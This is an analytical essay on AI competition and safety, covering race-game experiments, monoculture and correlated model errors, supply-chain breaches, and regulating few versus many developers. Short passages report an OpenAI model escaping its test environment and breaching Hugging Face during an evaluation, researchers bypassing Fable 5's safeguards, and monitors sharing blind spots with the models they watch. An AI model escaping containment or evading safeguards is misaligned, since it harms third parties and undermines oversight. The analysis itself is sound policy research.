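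OpenAI's two-week slowdown shows that competitive pressure doesn't make restraint impossible. But it came after a public accident that had harmed another company, so OpenAI had business reasons to fix the problem. Two weeks is also a small part of a lead measured in months. Anthropic, which had disclosed similar break-ins, was pausing some of its own evaluations that summer, as MPR News reports, so OpenAI's closest rival had slowed some of its work too. Before the accident, OpenAI had left many uses of its models unmonitored, though that alone does not show that competition was the reason.

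### Safety grades and market position

If being behind makes companies careless, the followers should have worse safety records than the leaders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks outside experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The grades of December 2025 can be set beside Epoch AI's estimates of computing power for the same month:

| Developer | Share of the five American developers' computing power | Safety grade |
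|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | C |
| Anthropic | 19% | C+ |
| Meta | 16% | D |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 10% | D |

The Chinese developers, which trail the American leaders in capability, did no better. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. The experts thus judged the three leading developers safer than the rest, although none did well. If a strong market position made companies careless, one would expect the opposite.

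It's hard to say why the leaders did better, because eight companies are too few to separate the possible explanations. The leaders may have had more room to be careful because they were ahead. Money alone is a poor explanation, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. The companies' founders may also have had different values. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and their company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. The index also depends heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive developer can get a worse grade than its practices deserve.

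### Competition and capability rose together

The same difficulty affects the rest of the company evidence. Between 2023 and 2026, more developers reached the frontier, but their models also became much more capable. A company might weaken a promise because its rivals are close or because a rule written for weaker models no longer works. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a danger threshold, which would be a problem for a strict pause rule even without competitors. Similarly, companies may have shown restraint in 2026 because their models had become more alarming, whether or not competition had eased.

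In Chile, researchers could compare the same inspection firm before and after a rival arrived. Nobody can observe the same AI developer and model both with and without competitors. In experiments, researchers can at least hold the technology constant and observe how people respond to a rival.

### The race game

The experiments use a game that *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a mathematical model. Two teams race through a number of development steps and choose at each step to be safe or unsafe. Safe work has a cost, while unsafe work is free and *s* times faster. Each step brings a small benefit, which the teams share according to their speed. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams split if they tie. A team that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the risk is half that for a team that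 is unsafe half the time.

Suppose that the prize is close and so large that the smaller benefits and costs hardly matter. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones, so they earn *s* times as much per step if they avoid a setback. Both teams are better off being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That does not mean that they will be safe. Han and colleagues assume that teams imitate whatever strategy is more successful. Safety tends to spread if it does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it *s* times sooner. Safety therefore spreads only if

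*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the teams learn to be safe without regulation. Below 33%, both gain from speed, though the calculation counts only the teams' own payoffs. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if both were safe, but they end up unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there but can do harm elsewhere.

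Additional teams widen the dilemma zone. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it is that at least one is unsafe. If every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the upper threshold rises from 78% with two teams to 88% with three and 94% with five, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. This supports the claim that firms race harder when there are more of them, though for a different reason than in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan.

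The result applies to a race that will end soon. If the prize is very far away, the income from each step matters more than winning, and unsafe teams generally do badly unless the risk of a setback is low. In that case, Han and colleagues find that the chance of getting caught affects behavior more than the gain in speed does.

### How people play it

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this game online, with each player running a company. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5, and unsafe development also paid more each round. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points.

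Only a winner, or a player who tied for first place, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a race of nine rounds, a player can expect these payoffs, in points:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
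| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, players who race do no worse than they would if they all stayed safe. At 60% or 90%, they lose a lot by racing, and always being unsafe is a bad choice even against a safe rival. But a little risk is very tempting. At 90%, a player who is unsafe in one of nine rounds against an always-safe rival wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

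The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, also did not predict how often they acted unsafely.

The researchers also looked for other patterns among the 338 players they analysed, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just made a safe move, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would then be unsafe about 65% of the time.

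The effect in the paper's title, falling behind, has weaker support than the response to a rival's last move, which resembles the fast version of the race to the bottom that Williams and colleagues fear. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. The effect also disappears, and may even reverse, for leaders who have just taken a risk themselves.

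The experiment provides limited evidence about the effects of competition. Every participant had exactly one rival and the same prize, so the researchers did not compare stronger with weaker competition. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. That difference could make real developers less careful than the players, although the law and their reputations could make them more careful.

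### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for humans.

These numbers do not measure how safe the models are in general. Telling a model that the executive it was playing liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may also have understood the game poorly. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

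The study is still interesting because it varied the number of rivals. Two of the models played races with three, four and five companies, and their shares of unsafe choices were:

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding rivals did not steadily increase risk-taking in either model, although Han and colleagues' theory predicts that it widens the dilemma zone. More companies also meant lower payoffs, because they shared a fixed benefit each round. When all the companies were safe, each gained 0.33 points a round with three companies and lost 0.2 points with five. Even a clear increase in unsafe choices could therefore have come from the lower payoffs rather than the number of rivals.

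## Concentration as a source of single points of failure and attack

Even a careful developer can create danger when it dominates the market, because so much depends on it. If most hospitals and banks use one model, a fault in that model can disrupt all of them on the same day. If one company has the most capable system, a thief or saboteur only has to get past that company's defenses. And if every developer relies on the same chip factory or cloud company, a failure there can stop them all. Adding developers helps if users can switch from a broken model to a working one, but not if the developers share a supplier that fails. It also gives thieves more targets.

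### The arithmetic of a breach

If each of ten developers independently has a 2% chance of a serious security breach in any year, the chance that at least one of them has a breach that year is about 18%.

Whether ten developers are more dangerous than one depends on the kind of harm. If a saboteur secretly tampers with a model, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people who use it. If each firm has a 2% chance of such a breach each year, one firm with 100 million users exposes an average of 2 million people a year. Ten firms with 10 million users each together expose the same number on average. But ten firms are safer against this kind of harm, because exposing everyone in the same year would take ten separate breaches, and users of a sabotaged model can switch to one that still works once the sabotage is discovered.

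Theft is different because a thief needs only one copy. If a single stolen model is enough to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter how many customers its developer had, and the yearly risk is 18% with ten firms instead of 2% with one. Over ten years, the risk is 87% with ten firms and 18% with one.

Real developers share suppliers, so their breaches are not independent. Suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a supplier that all ten use. There is a 1% chance of a breach at the supplier, which exposes every firm, and each firm also has a 1% chance of a breach of its own:

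| | One firm | Ten independent firms | Ten firms with a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 2% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Chance that every firm suffers one | 2% | Almost zero | 1% |
| Average share of users exposed | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The shared supplier brings back half the risk of a total loss that ten separate firms had removed.

The 18% figure also depends on each of the ten firms attracting as many attacks as the single firm would. If a fixed number of attackers spread evenly over ten firms, each firm's risk falls to about 0.2% and the total is 2% again. Attackers are more likely to look for the weakest firm, so the true figure is probably between 2% and 18%. But only firms with a dangerous model count, and a theft matters less once others can match the stolen model. Since open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking skills in October 2026,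 keeping a model with such skills secret may give defenders only about half a year.

### Many users of one model

In a monoculture, many users rely on the same or very similar systems and so fail together. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the problem for algorithms in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

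For example, five banks might each choose between a shared model that misjudges 10% of loan applicants and their own staff, who misjudge 12%. Each bank makes fewer mistakes with the model and has no reason to consider the chance that all five banks will misjudge the same applicant. That chance is 10% with the shared model but only 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000, with five independent staffs.

Businesses already buy most of their AI from a few developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting business software to language models in late 2025. Bengio and colleagues point out that when many applications run on one model, a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. They add that problems are hard to fix after release because the repair disrupts users. A developer that found a dangerous flaw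 in a dominant model would have to choose between leaving the model running and cutting off a large part of the economy. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* noted little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure.

The best-known precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage disabled systems at airports, hospitals and government agencies, according to *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. A company can therefore be a single point of failure without being close to a monopoly, if everyone else depends on its customers. CrowdStrike could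 have limited the damage without any change in market structure by sending the update to a few customers first.

Financial authorities have similar worries about AI. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a way AI could threaten the whole financial system.

An outage ends when service returns, but mistakes that a shared model introduces into other products can remain. In March 2026, Amazon's online store failed several times within days, after the company required most of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, although Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. If thousands of companies used the same coding model, correcting it would not remove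 the faults it had already written into their programs.

### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

Ten developers protect users from a monoculture only if their models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. They then counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

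| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer explained little of this. On HELM, two models from one company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 7 points. Accuracy had a stronger influence. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern has continued since late 2024, when the newest models in the study came out, frontier models offer the least diversity.

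The same is true of predictions about the world. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so one model's errors accounted for more than half of the variation in another's. The paper suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, that developers trained them in similar ways to be helpful, and that they share a basic architecture. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an event that seemed very unlikely happens. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions during training, which would make their forecasts look more alike.

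*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader objection. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect without a monoculture, and a simple baseline ignores the difficulty of the questions. Take two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 45% right. Even if the models are independent on every individual question, both fail on

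½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.55² ≈ 15%.

The extra joint failures come entirely from the hard questions.

A hospital that keeps a second model as a backup has the same problem whatever the cause, because both models fail together 15% of the time instead of 9%. The cause matters more for policy. If models fail together because they share training data, developers with different data would add real diversity. If they do so because some tasks are hard for this kind of technology, another developer using it would add little.

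Kim and colleagues also measured how much partial diversity helps by simulating a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms with the same job description all used one model, they would interview the same people and exclude the other 75%. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, the share was around 20%, so using different models removed most of the shared exclusion, but far from all of it. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any good recruiter would reject.

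Greater diversity can also reduce accuracy. In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company. Those models had more similar errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A government that required companies to use more varied but weaker models might therefore make mistakes more common but less likely to coincide.

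Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, and shared errors also make these checks less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more. A safety monitor might have the same blind spots as the model it watches, and buying the monitor from another developer would only partly solve the problem. However, the study used exam questions, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring for dangerous behavior.

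These results weaken the case for fragmentation as a remedy for monoculture. Several firms that train their models in similar ways give some protection, but less than one would expect from the number of firms. Similar technology can also make firms race to release first.

### Suppliers that every developer needs

Competition among developers gives no protection when a supplier they share fails. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of 4,520 organizations from business relationships that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The paper argues that choke points in such a network can turn a local shock into a system-wide one. Google had the most direct links, but Nvidia had more organizations within two steps downstream than Google's 1,773.

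These counts show how far a shock might spread but not how much damage it would do, since a link can be anything from a vital supply contract to a loose partnership. The map is also most complete around large developers, because Cen and colleagues started their search from 36 of them. It still shows dependencies that a list of suppliers would miss. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft license, so trouble at either American company could affect ByteDance.

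Corrigan reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 31%, 24% and 11% of the cloud market in early 2024, and that the vast majority of commercial AI developers depended on at least one of them. In October 2025, a fault in a single Amazon cloud region in Virginia interrupted thousands of websites and apps. A month later, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who paid for these two competing services as a precaution could have lost access to both.

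ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at nearly the same time on September 3, 2026. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its largest number for that service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Using models from several developers did not protect the coding tool Cursor, which also had problems and blamed them on the failures of Claude and Grok.

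Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' different explanations. OpenAI found a routing error and fixed it after about half an hour, though it had more trouble later. Anthropic mentioned an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had an outage at its Memphis data center and apologized to the partners that use its computers. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, so Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI's error looks separate. Users who left one failed service may also have overloaded the others.

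A backup is much less useful if it can fail from the same cause as the main service. If two services are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, they are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a supplier they share, they are down at the same time for about 44 hours a year.

A disaster at a chip factory would take effect more slowly than a cloud outage. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so users might notice nothing for months, but developers could not add computing capacity and would have trouble replacing broken hardware. This would hurt the economy but would not necessarily make AI more dangerous, and it might slow the race. Dependence on a few factories also gives regulators a place to apply controls.

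An attack on a supplier can also spread to its users. Hugging Face contained the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models during a test and kept its supply chain intact, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). If the break-in had instead compromised the models that Hugging Face distributes, it could have harmed developers who had nothing to do with the test.

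### Whether large firms are harder to rob

Defenders of large firms reply that these firms can afford better security. Much of the cost of security is fixed, because a small developer needs the same secure buildings, expert staff and round-the-clock monitoring as a large one to keep out the same spies. If a first-rate program costs $200 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $2 billion. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that smaller companies may not be able to keep up with increasingly complex attacks that use AI.

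Weaker security at small firms makes theft much more likely in a fragmented industry. If each of ten small firms has a yearly risk of 5% instead of 2%, the chance that at least one loses its model in a given year rises from 18% to 40%. For the ten firms together to be as safe as one large firm with a 2% risk, each would need a risk of about 0.2%, a tenth of the large firm's, with less money to spend on security.

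But a company's own defenses do not protect what it shares with others. In spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. Developers removed the code within hours, but it had already affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated whether the breach had affected them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed leading developers' training methods. An attack on one shared supplier thus put the secrets of three rivals at risk.

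Information from the Mercor breach then helped a small group of outsiders gain access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond one vendor's environment, The Next Web reported.

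This was unauthorized use, which is less serious than theft of the model itself because Anthropic can cut off a user, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the parameters. The incident is evidence that a restricted release is hard to keep restricted, but only weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the parameters.

Lindner thought the leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies, and he estimated that thousands of people there probably had access. If each of 5,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does is 39%. With 500 people, it is 5%. The number of people with access to a model may therefore matter more than the number of developers, and a dominant company tends to have more staff, contractors and customers. A large developer can use its wealth to protect a model well, but only if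 it also keeps access narrow, which limits revenue from the model.

### CSET's case for a diversified market

Corrigan thinks the United States should encourage a more diverse AI market, in which large and small firms develop many types of products. Otherwise, he warns, the industry could become a "digital monoculture" of a few developers with nearly identical technologies and the same blind spots. That would leave it vulnerable to disruptions like the CrowdStrike outage and to surprises from abroad. For years, American developers concentrated on building ever-larger models. China's DeepSeek, which had limited access to American chips, then caught them off guard with a more efficient approach.

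He accepts that large firms have the resources to compete with state-backed Chinese companies, and he expects that American leadership would almost certainly suffer if those firms declined. But he doubts that the government should shield them from competition, because companies without serious rivals have less reason to try new methods. He compares them to the American carmakers that lost ground in the 1970s to Japanese makers of smaller, more efficient cars.

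Corrigan's example also shows why the number of firms is a poor measure of diversity. The six American companies he names as driving the industry were all building ever-larger language models. Splitting one of them in two would give thieves another target but give users little extra protection, because both halves would start with the same model, data and staff. Resilience depends more on developers using different methods and suppliers.

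His proposal for more competition among the companies that supply computing power fits the evidence better. A new cloud provider gives every developer another place to run its systems during an outage, without creating another frontier model that could be stolen. The benefit depends on developers keeping their systems ready to move, which costs money even when there is no outage. The policy could also add competitors to the race, because cheaper and more plentiful computing could help new developers reach the frontier.

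## Regulating a few firms and regulating many

Every additional developer makes more work for regulators. To enforce a safety rule, a regulator has to find the developers whose models might be dangerous, inspect their work, and stop any that refuse to comply.

Regulators can easily find a company that fills several data centers and sells to millions of people, but a small team that trains a model on rented chips may stay unknown until it publishes the result. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Most of the relevant developers have also signed a code of practice, according to the Commission, and its AI Office has held technical discussions with them about their safety work. This approach works well for a few known companies that want to sell in Europe.

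Inspecting AI models requires experts, who are scarce. Suppose a thorough review occupies ten experts for a month and the regulator employs 40, so it can complete 48 reviews a year. That is enough for five developers that each release four models a year, which require 20 reviews. With 30 such developers, the regulator would need to complete 120, so it would have to skip most of the models or examine each one less carefully.

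Getting every developer to obey an order to stop is harder when there are more of them, and one holdout may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 77% with five developers and 21% with 30.

Fines may not be enough to make developers comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Three percent is about 11 days of revenue, which a leading developer might be willing to pay to release a model a month before its rivals. A developer with almost no revenue faces the €15 million maximum but may not have the money. In serious cases, the Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which threatens a large company much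 more than the fine does.

### How the rules choose their targets

Regulators cannot know how dangerous a model is before someone tests it, so they take the amount of computing used to train it as a rough guide. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and modification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large training run into smaller ones. SB 53 places additional obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

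An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost roughly $140 million. That is far more than a small startup could afford, but the chips amount to less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

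A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

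They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it goes to training models for release. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

The forecast depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest training run uses half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train a model that big, compared with at most 20 if it uses 5%. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, so they partly assume the fragmentation that would make regulation difficult. They also count models rather than developers. Sixteen new models a year could come from four developers, and a regulator could supervise four much more easily than 16.

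If the threshold rises with the largest training run, regulators have a manageable number of models to supervise, but they stop supervising a model once the frontier has moved far enough ahead. That makes sense if the main danger comes from new capabilities, but much less sense if the model can help someone build a biological weapon, because it can still do so after better models exist.

Lawmakers can revise a fixed threshold, though perhaps not quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that provision.

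### Capability outside the regulated group

As chips and training methods improve, developers need fewer chips and operations to reach the same capability. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. Suppose that better training methods also halve the number of operations needed each year. After three years, a model that took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold. Each chip also does 4.5 times as much work, so the developer needs about 900 chips instead of 32,000. A year later, the model falls below the European threshold too.

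Open-weight release quickly makes a model harder to regulate. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the company loses control of the model's parameters once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The regulator would then have to supervise everyone with a copy, some of whom will remove the model's safeguards, instead of a single developer.

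American rules do little about open-weight models. The government's review of new models exempts them, according to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind closed ones in hacking skills, so supervising closed models alone may not delay the spread of a dangerous skill for long.

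A regulator may be able to monitor AI developers' suppliers even if it cannot monitor a hundred developers directly. Nvidia makes most of the chips, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If those companies had to report every customer that used 32,000 chips for several months, the regulator could use the reports to find new frontier developers. It could also stop a developer by requiring the suppliers to stop providing it with chips.

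This makes fragmentation less of a problem for regulating large training runs, but not for regulating what people do with finished models. Running a published model may take only a few servers, which many companies already own. A run on 900 chips is also much easier to hide among ordinary cloud customers than one on 32,000. Controlling chips can therefore let regulators oversee frontier development even with many developers, while the capabilities of a few years ago spread beyond their control. Khawam accepts that controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right choke points.

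### One letter to one company

The American government showed in 2026 how quickly it could act when only a few companies mattered. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and agencies assess the models' hacking skills in a classified process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it does not authorize a mandatory license.

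Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

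Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

The government thus took a model away from hundreds of millions of people with one letter to one company. It then influenced OpenAI without issuing an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but in such a small industry every developer certainly knew about the shutdown.

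A government that can stop a model may still be unable to judge whether it is dangerous. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a bypass, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the government removed a model that was no more dangerous than competitors it left on sale. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

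The government finished its framework in August and kept it secret. Officials briefed only a handful of companies, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that others might not take part because they knew too little about it. Officials can privately brief every leading American developer, but not newcomers they don't know about. They had also told the government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

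This secrecy is workable because there are so few developers. Officials can make private deals with three or four companies, which leaves room for favoritism, but they could not negotiate with each of 30 and would need written rules. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and was fighting the company in court. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate but sees little reason to trust an administration with that history.

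Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help both attackers and developers who want to train their models to pass it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise based on older export controls on encryption. The government published the key length at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI developer would likewise know in advance whether its model needed a review, without knowing the test questions.

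### How a few firms can shape their own rules

Regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gains enough influence to shape its own rules, is easier for a few firms than for many. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry $100 million and a lobbying campaign for it costs $5 million. If four equal firms share the saving, each gains $25 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. If 100 equal firms share it, each gains $1 million, so none would profit from paying for the campaign alone, and each would prefer that others paid.

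Large firms may also want stricter rules. Compliance, like security, is largely a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a rule drives a smaller firm out of the market, a larger one may earn more from the customers it gains than it spends on compliance.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking this kind of advantage. He argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei proposes, and that a ten-person startup could not comply. Miller gives no cost figures. A ten-person startup is unlikely to spend $140 million on a training run, so a high computing threshold would normally exempt it. His objection will be stronger if training costs fall and the threshold stays the same.

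Lobbying by AI companies has grown quickly. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, and each figure was a quarterly record for the company (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026). These are small sums for the companies. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent almost 5,000 times as much on computing as on lobbying.

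Campaign spending is much larger, and it supports opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

These sums do not show what the money achieved. Lobbying reports do not show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026).

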